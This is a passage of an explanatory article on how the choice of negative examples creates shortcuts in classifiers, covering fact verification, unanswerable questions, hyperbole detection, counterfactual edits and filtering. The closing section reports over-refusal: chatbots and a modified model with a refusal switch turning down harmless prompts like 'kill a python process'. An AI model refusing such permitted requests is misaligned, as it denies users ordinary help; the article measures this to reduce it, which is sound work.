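A retrieved passage that looks insufficient may still be enough to judge the claim, so two annotators examined 250 candidate near-miss and cited passages without seeing how Qiu and colleagues had produced them. They found that 27 of the passages (10.8%) supported or refuted the claim, which makes them mislabelled negatives, much like the unchecked positives in DocRED. Of the 223 valid examples, 195 were hard, and 54 of those belonged to claims kept out of training.

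Most of the wrong answers on these 54 cases were "supported". After training on placeholders, DeBERTa labeled 87% of the cases supported and 13% refuted, and gave NEI an average probability of .013. After training on unrelated passages, it still labeled 57% supported. Users of a fact-checking system with this fault would see a claim marked as supported when the passage merely discusses the same subject.

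With so few cases, only large differences are reliable. The near-miss model's recall of .691 has a 95% interval of .593 to .790, which includes the cited model's .679, so we can't tell which of the two has the higher recall. The placeholder model scored zero out of 54, and its interval reaches only .066, so the near-miss model clearly did better.

The balanced mixture had the best recall, .915, and also beat the hard mixture on the two hard constructions. The mixtures combine whole training sets, so the balanced one may have contained more examples, and its advantage doesn't establish that easy negatives help a model with hard ones. In a later experiment with a different model, Qiu and colleagues kept the training size equal, and the hard mixture did slightly better on hard cases.

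They found a similar collapse on HoVer, a dataset of claims that can only be checked by combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They made NEI examples by removing one of the necessary facts. A model trained on placeholders scored 0.000 on these examples, while a model trained on the missing-fact examples scored 0.835 on them and 0.973 on placeholders. Nobody had checked by hand whether the remaining facts were insufficient.

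### Do large language models make this obsolete?

A developer can now prompt a large language model without training it on any negatives, which might avoid the problem. Qiu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model that generates text. They first tried it without further training, then fine-tuned it on training sets of 831 examples that differed only in their NEI evidence, using five seeds for each kind of set.

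| Qwen2.5-7B | NEI F1, placeholders | NEI F1, related passages | Recall, checked cases | F1 for "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | .847 | .793 | .963 | .532 |
| Placeholders only | 1.000 | .054 | .011 | .645 |
| Hard mixture | .920 | .834 | .900 | .784 |
| Balanced mixture | .955 | .817 | .856 | .795 |

Without fine-tuning, Qwen recognised 96% of the hard cases, more than any DeBERTa model did. Some of that came from answering "not enough information" (NEI) too often. On the main test set, it labelled 45.3% of examples NEI when 34.5% were, and only 9.3% refuted when 22.6% were.

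After fine-tuning on placeholders, recall fell to .011, or about three correct answers in 270 (54 cases with each of five seeds). A model that handles insufficient evidence well when prompted can therefore lose that ability when fine-tuned on a badly built dataset.

The balanced mixture appears to have lowered recall from .963 to .856, but the resulting model was better overall. It answered NEI for 34.3% of the examples, almost exactly the true share. Qiu and colleagues also showed each model 114 claims twice, once with evidence that settled the claim and once with evidence that didn't. Qwen got both answers right for 54% of the claims before fine-tuning, 13% after training on placeholders and 65% after training on the balanced mixture.

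This is one fairly small model, far behind the best models of late 2026. Qiu and colleagues had planned to include Llama-3.1-8B but left it out of the fine-tuning because its answers depended too much on the order of the labels. The results show that a language model can fail in this way, but they don't show how often current ones do. Stronger reasoning doesn't guarantee better judgment here. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) cites earlier findings that models trained to reason at length were worse at declining to answer unanswerable questions, and adds that such models often represent internally that a problem has no solution without stating it in their answers.

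### Earlier versions of the test

The idea is older than NEI-CAP. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, a large fact-verification dataset, from Wikipedia. The NEI claims came without evidence, so the team had to add some to train a model. They tried a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia and a sentence from the page that best matched the claim.

When the system was given the annotators' own evidence for the supported and refuted claims, its accuracy was 88.0% after training on random sentences and 80.8% after training on matching pages. When it had to find its own evidence, training on matching pages gave the higher accuracy, 52.1% against 50.4%. The difference grew to 32.6% against 23.5% when an answer counted only if the evidence was also right. The search returned related pages, and the model trained on random sentences often mistook them for proof or disproof.

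Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, compared human-written and automatic negatives for question answering. Their dataset, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to an older set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowd workers wrote each new question so that the paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer. One worker asked for the name of a 1937 treaty that the paragraph mentions but doesn't name, and the tempting wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the paragraph also mentions.

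They also made negatives automatically in two ways. One method paired a question with a different paragraph from the same article that shared some of the question's words. The other changed a name, a number or an adjective in an answerable question. The F1 below measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, and gives full marks for correctly declining to answer.

| Negatives in training and test | Best F1 |
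|---|---|
| Question with a changed word | 89.6 |
| Question with another paragraph | 83.0 |
| Question written by a crowd worker | 67.6 |

The answerable test questions were the same in all three rows, so the human-written negatives were clearly harder for these models. But each model was trained and tested on the same kind of negative, as in HYPO, so these are diagonal cells too.

*Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019) offers a little evidence about transfer. It added automatically generated negatives to a BERT model's training data and tested the model on human-written ones. Adding questions paired with a different paragraph raised F1 by 0.4 points, adding questions with a changed word raised it by 1.1, and adding questions from a model trained to write unanswerable ones raised it by 1.9. The gains are small partly because BERT also trained on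 the human-written negatives.

Later models largely solved SQuAD 2.0 when trained and tested on the same kind of unanswerable question. The best of the three models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested had a test F1 of 66.3, compared with 89.5 for people. By June 2021, the top entry on Stanford's leaderboard had reached 93.2. These scores don't show how a system would handle other kinds of unanswerable questions.

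Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) tested this more directly in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They trained classifiers to detect unanswerable questions from the internal activity of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They trained each classifier on one of four datasets and tested it on all four. Recall was about 87% on the training dataset's own test questions and fell by an average of 30.2% on the other datasets. A simpler method, which scores a question along the line between the average activity for answerable and unanswerable questions, started at about 83% and fell by only 7.4%.

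These datasets differ in subject and style as well as in how their negatives were made, so the poor results can't be attributed to construction alone. Wrong labels may also have contributed. In two of the datasets, negatives were made by replacing the right paragraph with a similar one, which sometimes also answers the question. Lavi and colleagues examined 25 errors on supposedly unanswerable questions from one of these datasets and found that 11 had the wrong label.

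PAWS tests paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training set, Quora Question Pairs, takes most of its negatives from related questions that share few words, so a model can do well on it by counting shared words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) made harder pairs for *PAWS* by swapping words within a sentence, and five people judged each resulting pair. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" use the same words but have different meanings.

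BERT trained on the Quora pairs correctly classified 90.5% of ordinary Quora test pairs and 33.5% of the PAWS pairs. (*Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports nearly the same figures, 91.3% and 32.2%.) Since 31.3% of the PAWS pairs are true paraphrases, BERT did about as well on them as labeling every pair a paraphrase would. Adding 11,988 PAWS pairs to the training set raised its accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% and left its accuracy on the ordinary pairs unchanged.

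The positives in PAWS also share unusually many words, so this test does not isolate the effect of the negatives. It does show that new examples help only a model that can use them. A classifier that compares the words of two sentences but almost ignores their order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%.

### How to read a matrix and what to report

It is safest to start by comparing scores within a column, because they all come from the same test set. In the near-miss column of the SciFact matrix, the model trained on the balanced mixture scored .802, which shows that a model can do well on this test and that the placeholder model's zero is a real failure. If every model had scored poorly, the negatives might have been mislabelled or too hard for any of them. The column should also include the score for a constant answer, such as the .51 for always answering NEI.

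Some low scores come from a badly placed threshold. A model may rank negatives below positives correctly but need a different probability threshold for a new kind of test example. When Lavi and colleagues reset only the threshold for each new dataset, their simpler method came within 2.6% of its matched scores on average. A builder can check for this by reporting AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, or by choosing a new threshold on separate validation data. If the ranking is also wrong, the model needs different training examples.

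The matrix doesn't show which cue caused a failure. The SciFact constructions differ in length and in how many words they share with the claim, as well as in what the evidence establishes. Simple measurements of this kind alone distinguished the 114 short passages from the longer hard cases with 99.7% accuracy. Qiu and colleagues tried to compare passages of matched length and overlap, but had too few to reach a conclusion.

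They recommend that anyone who publishes results on insufficient evidence report six things:

1. how the builder made each negative
2. the surface features of each construction, such as length and word overlap
3. which hard examples people have checked, with a margin of error for small sets
4. a score for each construction and for the worst one, next to any overall score
5. how often the model wrongly answers "supported" and how often "refuted"
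6. the model and how the developer trained it

Other tasks need an equivalent of the fifth item. In question answering, a single F1 score may not show whether a model chose the wrong words or answered when it should have declined. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) distinguishes these errors by asking 13 recent models for a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether the report contains an answer.

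The developer of a hyperbole detector can report recall on the hyperboles once, then a separate false alarm rate for each kind of negative. Suppose a test has 900 photo captions and 100 same-word sentences, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the captions and 40% of the same-word sentences. The overall false alarm rate is 4.9%, which looks acceptable, but the detector would be of little use on a sports website where people write about real marathons. Developers should therefore choose how to build negatives based on the text the detector will be used on. Qiu and colleagues suggest including at least one easy kind, to expose shortcuts, and one closely related kind that people have checked. Only results on the closely related kind are evidence that the model can do the task.

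## Reducing shortcuts by matching, editing, mixing and extra labels

Once an audit or cross-construction test exposes a shortcut, a dataset builder can choose different negatives, edit examples, add labels, or train the classifier differently. Builders usually try different negatives first because this requires no new writing.

### Matching the negatives

To match a cue, the builder samples negatives until the cue is about as common among them as among the positives. The cues are usually source, date, length and telltale words. Matching takes little effort when the pool of negatives is large, and Boisson and colleagues' matched metaphor sample suggests that it can work.

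But matching one cue can make another more predictive. Suppose a builder has 100 hyperboles from product reviews. Of these, 40 contain a telltale word such as "marathon" and 60 contain a personal pronoun such as "I" or "my". The table shows three invented sets of 100 negatives and the accuracy of rules that each use one cue.

| Negatives | With a telltale word | With a pronoun | Telltale-word rule | Pronoun rule |
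|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reviews | 5 | 58 | 67.5% | 51% |
| Encyclopedia sentences matched on telltale words | 40 | 4 | 50% | 78% |
| Reviews matched on both | 40 | 60 | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, the builder has removed one cue but created a stronger one. HYPO's same-word sentences from Wikipedia carry this risk. In the third row, neither cue is useful alone, but the two may still combine differently in each class. Suppose all 40 hyperboles with a telltale word also have a pronoun, while only 10 of the negatives have both. Then 40 hyperboles and 10 negatives have neither. A rule that labels a sentence as hyperbole when it has both cues or neither is right 80% of the time.

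The builder can avoid this by matching on several features at once, for example by pairing each hyperbole with a negative from the same source that contains the same telltale word and has a similar length. Each added condition leaves fewer candidate negatives, and the builder may have to discard positives that have no match.

*When More is Less* (2023) describes this drawback in medical data from pairs of hospitals, where the hospital can act as a cue, as in the pneumonia example. Discarding examples until a disease was equally common in both hospitals' data often, but not always, improved performance on the group where the model did worst. Balancing the data this way helped more consistently when the researchers kept the amount of training data fixed, so the lost data probably caused some of the failures.

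### Editing training examples in both directions

If no suitable negatives exist, people can make them with minimal edits, the smallest changes that give a text a different correct label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowd workers turn favourable film reviews into unfavourable ones and vice versa. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. *Counterfactually augmented data* is a training set containing both the original and edited texts.

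The table gives accuracy on original and revised reviews for a support vector machine (SVM) that uses word frequencies, and for BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

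The SVM trained only on the original reviews did no better than guessing on the revised ones. It had learned, for instance, to associate "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so in the combined data these words occur equally often in both classes and no longer predict the label.

BERT trained on the combined reviews was also more accurate on other kinds of text than BERT trained on the same number of original reviews. It scored 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on tweets, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews. It was slightly less accurate on ordinary film reviews (88.5% against 90.2%).

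Editing still left traces, since BERT could tell original from revised reviews 77.3% of the time. These traces don't reveal the label by themselves, because the workers revised reviews from both classes and half of each class is revised. HYPO lacks this protection, because people rewrote only its hyperboles.

Kaushik and colleagues did the same with SNLI, the inference dataset, producing several versions of each sentence pair. Training on the combined original and edited data weakened the hypothesis-only shortcut. A classifier that saw only the second sentence was then 44.0% accurate on ordinary SNLI, compared with 60.2% after training on the same amount of original data. Always choosing the most common label would give 34.7%.

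The two datasets cost $10,778 in worker payments, and workers spent about five minutes on each review and four on each sentence. New reviews may well be cheaper to collect than edited ones, so a builder should compare new and edited reviews at equal cost as well as in equal numbers.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses similar edits for testing. A *contrast set* is a group of texts made by changing one test example slightly, usually so that its correct label changes. For a hyperbole detector, "The film lasted forever" could become "The film lasted three hours", which is literal, and "The film lasted three hundred hours", which is hyperbolic again. A classifier that treats any number as a sign of literal language would misclassify the last one.

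The score to report is consistency, the share of sets in which the classifier labels every text correctly. On pairs with opposite labels, a classifier that ignores the edit has an accuracy of 50% but a consistency of zero.

The researchers made contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and the models they tested scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original test sets. Editing about 1,000 examples took one person roughly a week, though this varied a lot between datasets. The researchers recommend that a dataset's creators do the editing, since they know best what the label is supposed to mean. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the edits may then target that model's quirks.

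A contrast set can show that a classifier has failed, but a good score doesn't prove that the classifier has learned the task, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### When edits weaken a cue

How often should an edit change the label? In *Competency Problems*, the source of the earlier test for single cues, Gardner and colleagues work this out for a simplified case. Suppose a share q of the texts containing some word are positive. Editors change other parts of these texts, leave the word in place, and change the correct label with probability s, which the paper calls edit sensitivity. After editing, the share of texts with the word that are positive is

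q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s

If q is .8 and the edits never change the label, the share stays at .8. If they change it half the time, the share is .8 × .5 + .2 × .5 = .5, and the word no longer predicts the label. If they always change it, the share becomes .2, and the word is as strong a cue as before, but for the other label.

Real edits roughly follow this pattern. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about paragraphs, edits changed the label about 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no words in the edited questions had a statistically detectable link with the answer. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, word cues were about as strong after editing as before.

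Kaushik and colleagues also had workers reverse every label, but their results are compatible with this finding because they trained on the originals and the edited texts together. A word with a positive share of .8 in the originals has a share of .2 in the edited versions, so the average is .5. Builders who keep the originals should therefore reverse every label, while those who use only the edited texts should reverse about half.

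The formula assumes that an edit's chance of changing the label doesn't depend on which words the editor changes. Gardner and colleagues admit that people can't edit this way. If editors often reverse a label by inserting "not", then "not" becomes a new cue, so the dataset builder should repeat the single-cue test on the edited data.

### Why the gains from edits are often small

Edits can also teach a classifier to ignore useful evidence. In an example from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), two children are eating a pizza, from which it follows that "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make this statement false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number is the same in both versions, so it looks irrelevant, like "romantic" in the film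 reviews.

They analyse this with a linear model that has legitimate features, whose link with the label always holds, and spurious features, whose link disappears in the test data. If the edits cover all the legitimate features, the model learns to ignore the spurious ones. If they cover only some, the model gives too little weight to the rest. When legitimate and spurious features are equally informative in training, edits do more harm than good unless the edited features carry at least about 77% of the legitimate signal, measured as the squared distance between the class averages. This threshold applies only to the simplified model and doesn't indicate how many kinds of edit a real dataset needs.

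To test the idea on real edits, they trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 SNLI examples. One set contained only ordinary examples. In each of the others, half of the examples were edited versions, all made with the same kind of edit. The table shows accuracy on test examples made with each kind of edit.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
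|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions but lowered it by 14 points on edits that changed negation. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest kind of edit, generalized best to other kinds. On BoolQ, by contrast, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every kind of edit tested.

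Joshi and He raised accuracy on MultiNLI, which covers more varied text than SNLI, by using more kinds of edit without adding examples. But with more than about 2,000 training examples, models trained on ordinary SNLI data did better than models trained on the same amount of edited data. The edits also strengthened an old artifact, the link between negation and contradiction. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data.

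Other results they cite are also discouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman found that edited SNLI data didn't improve accuracy on new kinds of text. For question answering, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal found that edits were worthwhile only if they were much cheaper than new examples, but another team found that the two cost about the same.

Freer edits may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to rewrite film reviews with the opposite opinion, without keeping the changes minimal. In most tests on other kinds of text, classifiers trained with these rewrites did better than those trained with the human edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected. The human edits were more useful only when the test examples were also human edits. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of edit size, because the researchers steered the language model with models trained on a second sentiment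 dataset.

For hyperbole, the dataset builder can ask different writers to change different parts of a sentence, such as the number, the comparison, the extreme word or the situation. Recording the kind of edit also lets the builder leave one kind out of training and use it as a test. Both steps matter because many edits can follow one pattern, as in the edited Portuguese jokes, where many edits just replaced an invented word with a real one.

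### Mixing kinds of negative and filling in missing labels

A builder with several existing datasets can mix their negatives instead of writing new ones. The recipe from Katsios and colleagues is to use N/2 literal and N/2 absence-labelled negatives for every N positives. Because some of the negatives are figurative too, a detector can't succeed just by separating figurative from literal language.

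The idea is sensible, but the paper doesn't compare different mixtures. The closest evidence is from fact verification, where the balanced mixture in NEI-CAP did well on both easy and hard negatives. To test the idea, a builder could train one hyperbole detector on N literal negatives, one on N absence-labelled negatives and one on the mixture, then test all three on both kinds.

In the second half of their method, Katsios and colleagues try to fill in missing labels. They trained a separate detector for each of the six figures of speech, then ran all six on all 69,168 training sentences. If people had labelled a sentence as a metaphor and an idiom and the detectors also found a simile, the sentence gained a simile label. If the detectors missed the idiom, the researchers discarded the sentence. This removed 7,904 sentences, about 11%, and they trained a single model for all six figures on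 the other 61,264.

The main risk, which the paper acknowledges, is that the new model copies the detectors' mistakes. Human labels can expose these mistakes only for the figures of speech that annotators considered. Annotators of the irony corpus never judged hyperbole, so its labels can't be used to check whether a detector has wrongly found hyperbole there. People labelled only 4,093 sentences in the source datasets as hyperbole, but the filled-in training set has 13,699, so most of its hyperbole labels come from a detector alone.

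The 11% probably also underestimates how often the detectors were wrong, because each had trained on many of the same sentences and could have memorised their labels. The builder can avoid this by dividing the data into parts and labelling each part with detectors trained on the others. People should then check a sample of the added labels, including some from sentences that produced no conflict.

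Discarding conflicts also removes sentences that the detectors found difficult. Some have wrong human labels, but others are the unusual examples that a classifier most needs. Having people review the 7,904 sentences would have corrected the wrong labels and kept the unusual examples.

By the researchers' count, the combined model matched or beat the separate detectors on five of 13 test sets, and did so for some of the figures on three more. With cutoffs tuned on the detectors' labels, its weighted F1 for hyperbole was .77 on HypoGen, compared with .70 for the separate detector, but .64 on the MOVER sentences, compared with .71. The change could come from the added labels, the discarded sentences or the joint training, and the paper doesn't test them separately.

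### Training on extra labels

People can supply the missing labels instead. *A Match Made in Heaven* added hyperbole and metaphor labels and used them for *multi-task learning*, in which one model learns two tasks at once. In one version, the tasks shared a language model but had separate output layers. In the other, they shared every layer, and the model produced both labels together.

The table gives F1 for RoBERTa. The LCC and TroFi results come from smaller samples that the researchers drew to include more hyperboles.

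| Dataset and target label | Trained on one label | All layers shared |
|---|---|---|
| HYPO, hyperbole | .864 | .881 |
| HYPO-L, hyperbole | .667 | .687 |
| LCC, metaphor | .794 | .805 |
| TroFi, metaphor | .490 | .573 |

Sharing only the language model gave smaller gains, reaching .867 on HYPO and .799 on LCC. The paper reports that the improvements with all layers shared are statistically significant, but its test treats 30 results from overlapping training sets as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. Some other models got worse at the second task. For hyperbole on LCC, the F1 of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, fell from .564 to .499.

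On HYPO, these gains could mean that the model separates hyperbole from metaphor better, or that it has learned how often they occur together. Of the 1,418 sentences, 1,117 (79%) are either both hyperbolic and metaphorical or neither. If joint training raised accuracy by three points on those sentences and lowered it by three on the 301 that are only one of the two, overall accuracy would still rise by about 1.7 points, even though the model had become worse at telling the two figures apart.

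*A Match Made in Heaven* doesn't report scores for these groups. It gives examples in which joint training helped, such as "I'm not staying here any longer!", which the model trained on one label mistook for hyperbole. Selected examples can't show whether joint training helps across these groups.

The metaphor datasets offer some indirect evidence. If the non-hyperboles in the LCC sample were split evenly between metaphors and other sentences, as the totals suggest, about 42% of the metaphors were hyperbolic, compared with 14% of the other sentences. A rule that labels every hyperbole a metaphor and every other sentence a non-metaphor would then be about 60% accurate, or 64% if the two classes counted equally, up from 56% on all the annotated LCC sentences. Selecting more hyperboles therefore strengthened the link between hyperbole and metaphor, which the model might exploit.

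In the TroFi sample, hyperbole is almost equally common in both classes (29% and 28%), so it can't help much as a cue. Metaphor F1 still rose by .083, which suggests that joint training can help without using co-occurrence. But part of the gain came from predicting "metaphor" more often, and labeling every TroFi sentence a metaphor would give an F1 of .63, higher than either model's. The published precision and recall imply that accuracy rose only from about 57% to 60%.

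Dataset builders who have labels for both hyperbole and metaphor can test whether a hyperbole classifier relies on metaphor by reporting its accuracy on all four combinations of the two. They can also use the labels for matching, by keeping equal numbers of each combination. In HYPO, this would remove metaphor as a cue, but the smallest group has 107 sentences, so only 428 of the 1,418 would remain.

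In 2025, Zheng and colleagues applied a similar idea to prompted language models. Their system prompts the model to describe a sentence's emotion and then to identify what the sentence compares with what. It then looks for metaphor and uses the result to judge hyperbole, looks for hyperbole and uses the result to judge metaphor, and checks its answers. On HYPO, its F1 for hyperbole was .908, compared with .881 for the RoBERTa model above. Removing the exchange between the two judgments lowered F1 to .874, and removing the emotion step lowered it to .862.

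This system didn't train on HYPO, so it couldn't learn how often hyperbole and metaphor occur together there, though it may still have relied on a general expectation that they do. Removing the exchange also lowered F1 for both labels on TroFi, by .036 for hyperbole and .030 for metaphor, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on a strong link in the dataset. Each extra step also gives the model more text to reason with, so an unrelated extra question would have been a useful control. The method needs several model calls per sentence, and an early mistake can affect later steps.

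### Adversarial filtering

If the cues are unknown or too numerous to match, the builder can use *adversarial filtering*, which removes the examples that a classifier can easily label. In a common version, AFLite, many simple classifiers each train on a random part of the dataset and predict the labels of the rest. AFLite then removes the examples that most of the classifiers label correctly and repeats the process on those that remain.

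This can remove weak cues as well as obvious ones. A related method selected SNLI examples for which a model's predictions varied during training. Gardner and colleagues found that these examples had far fewer word cues than a random sample of the same size.

Filtering throws away a lot of data and can't supply the examples a dataset lacks. If "nobody" appears almost only in contradictions, removing the easy contradictions removes most uses of the word, so the classifier has few chances to learn what it means. Adding examples that use "nobody" but have other labels would teach it.

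Wrong labels also tend to survive filtering. If a positive example was labelled negative without being checked, a simple classifier that recognises it as positive will disagree with the label, so the filter will treat the example as difficult and keep it. If 200 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the filter keeps 2,500 examples, including all 200 errors, the error rate rises from 2% to 8%. The builder should check labels again after filtering.

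Filtering also works best against the classifiers that did the filtering, as the caption benchmark SugarCrepe showed. Schwartz and Stanovsky list several filtered datasets on which later models quickly improved. On SWAG, a test of choosing what happens next in a scene, accuracy rose from an early best of 59% to 86%. On its successor, HellaSWAG, it rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky see this as an arms race in which stronger models find subtler cues, though the scores alone can't show how much of the progress came from cues and how much from better understanding.

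### Product-of-experts training

A developer can also change the training instead of the data. In *product-of-experts* training, a deliberately limited classifier, the bias model, learns only the suspected cue. The main classifier then trains together with it. For two classes, the developer adds the two models' log-odds and calculates the loss from the sum. After training, the developer uses the main classifier alone.

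HYPO's metaphor counts show how this works. A bias model whose only input is whether a sentence is metaphorical gives every metaphorical sentence a .828 probability of being hyperbole, because 515 of the 622 are. Each example pushes the main classifier's log-odds towards the correct label by one minus the combined probability of that label. If the main classifier starts at even odds, each metaphorical hyperbole pushes by .172 and each metaphorical paraphrase by .828. The opposing totals, 515 × .172 and 107 × .828, are both about 89 and cancel out, so the main classifier learns nothing from metaphor alone and has to use differences between the metaphorical hyperboles and the metaphorical paraphrases.

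The method needs a bias model that captures the unwanted cue and little else. If the bias model also learns legitimate evidence, such as which words usually signal exaggeration, training pushes the main classifier less strongly to learn that evidence.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trains a main model on SNLI, giving less weight to examples on which a hypothesis-only model is confident, whether or not that model is right. Despite the paper's title, the method doesn't combine the two models' outputs. Mathew reports a small benefit. The two models agreed on 45.0% of examples, down from 49.85%, while the main model's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%.

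The paper also gives two conflicting accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. If the accuracy were 57.7%, the two models would both be right on at least 46.8% of the examples, so they couldn't agree on only 45.0%. If it were 45.8%, the hypothesis-only model would have missed much of the artifact, since other such models score nearly 70% on SNLI. The result is therefore weak evidence even for reweighting, and it doesn't test the standard method.

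### How much balancing is enough

All these remedies make cues less predictive, but Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a dataset can't be balanced completely and that trying to would be a mistake.

Their argument that it's impossible starts from the earlier point that a dataset can be balanced for single words without being balanced for pairs. Consider a task with two yes-or-no features, in which the correct label is positive when exactly one of them is present. Each feature alone is uninformative, but the pair determines the label. To balance the pairs, the builder would have to add each combination again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. The same happens in text if the builder balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest document.

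They also argue that people need default assumptions to understand language, because most texts leave out much of the context. Someone who receives a gift is usually happy, though not always. A model couldn't learn that default from data in which gifts please people exactly half the time. Similarly, "a million times" is usually an exaggeration in a hyperbole dataset, and a detector should learn this even though the phrase can be literal, as when a factory tests a switch a million times.

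Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest three alternatives to more balancing: giving models more context, letting them decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and relying less on training with large datasets. A dataset builder can apply the first two by including the sentence before each example and adding an "unclear" label. The label for "It took ages to build the castle" would then be hyperbolic, literal or unclear, depending on the preceding sentence.

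They argue convincingly against balancing every cue, but this doesn't rule out balancing particular ones, which they agree can improve results on new data. Kaushik and colleagues removed the link between film genre and opinion, and scores on ordinary reviews fell by less than two points. A builder can use Eisenstein's distinction, described in the section on auditing, to help decide which cues to balance. Making full stops equally common in jokes and serious texts loses nothing useful, but the link between "a million times" and hyperbole is worth keeping in the training data.

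Gardner and colleagues suggest collecting training and test examples by different procedures, so that cues from one are less likely to work in the other. For example, a dataset builder could keep "a million times" mostly hyperbolic in the training data, as it is in ordinary text, but use it equally often in literal and exaggerated sentences in the test data. A hyperbole detector that relies only on the phrase would then be right on half of those test sentences.

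## Benign examples for harm classifiers and activation probes

A classifier for harmful text needs examples of harmless text, and an activation probe that detects a language model's lies needs examples of honest answers. Badly chosen negatives can cause false alarms, which can get someone's comment removed or make a chatbot refuse a reasonable question.

### Words that sound harmful

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced one kind of false alarm to the training data. They studied comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled for toxicity. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. It was therefore more than six times as common in toxic comments as in the rest, so its presence alone multiplied the odds that a comment was toxic by more than six. Classifiers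 trained on such data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mentioned being gay, an error known as identity-term bias.

The researchers added non-toxic passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected identity terms, which reduced the bias and hardly changed overall performance. But the added passages came from articles, while the toxic examples were comments. A classifier could learn that identity terms are harmless in encyclopedia articles and still flag them in conversation.

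How researchers search for harmful text can have a similar effect. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found that words such as "football" and "commentator" predicted abuse in a widely used Twitter dataset. The collectors had searched for topics that attract sexist remarks, including women commentating on football, and the negatives contained too little ordinary talk about sport.

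*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tests for such errors with 29 kinds of short test case, 18 hateful and 11 not. The non-hateful cases include denials of hateful statements, quotations that condemn hate, insults aimed at objects, and slurs that members of a group use about themselves. Some differ from a hateful case by only a small edit. Developers can compare the scores for each kind to see which harmless uses the classifier gets wrong.

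### Safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones

A chatbot that refuses harmful requests also acts as a harm classifier. *Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

XSTest, a benchmark that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts are same-word negatives, like the sentences about real marathons in HYPO. *Safe Transformer* (2026) used XSTest to evaluate a language model with an added internal switch that controls whether it answers or refuses. The percentages come from the paper, and the last column is calculated from them.

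| Model | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused | Right decisions out of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.8% | 42.0% | 321 |
| Model with the automatic switch | 32% | 99.5% | 279 |

On the unsafe prompts alone, the switch would have looked nearly perfect. Across safe and unsafe prompts together, the modified model made fewer correct decisions than the original. This comparison treats refusing a safe prompt and answering an unsafe one as equally bad, which a developer may not accept, but it shows why a refusal rate should be reported with a false alarm rate.

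Developers can reduce over-refusal by training on near-miss negatives. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes FakeHarm, a set of benign training prompts that contain dangerous-sounding words or topics. It covers 18 types, including words with two meanings, figurative language, violent verbs with harmless targets, and sensitive terms in professional settings. The variety matters because a model trained only on "kill a process" might learn only an exception for computing.

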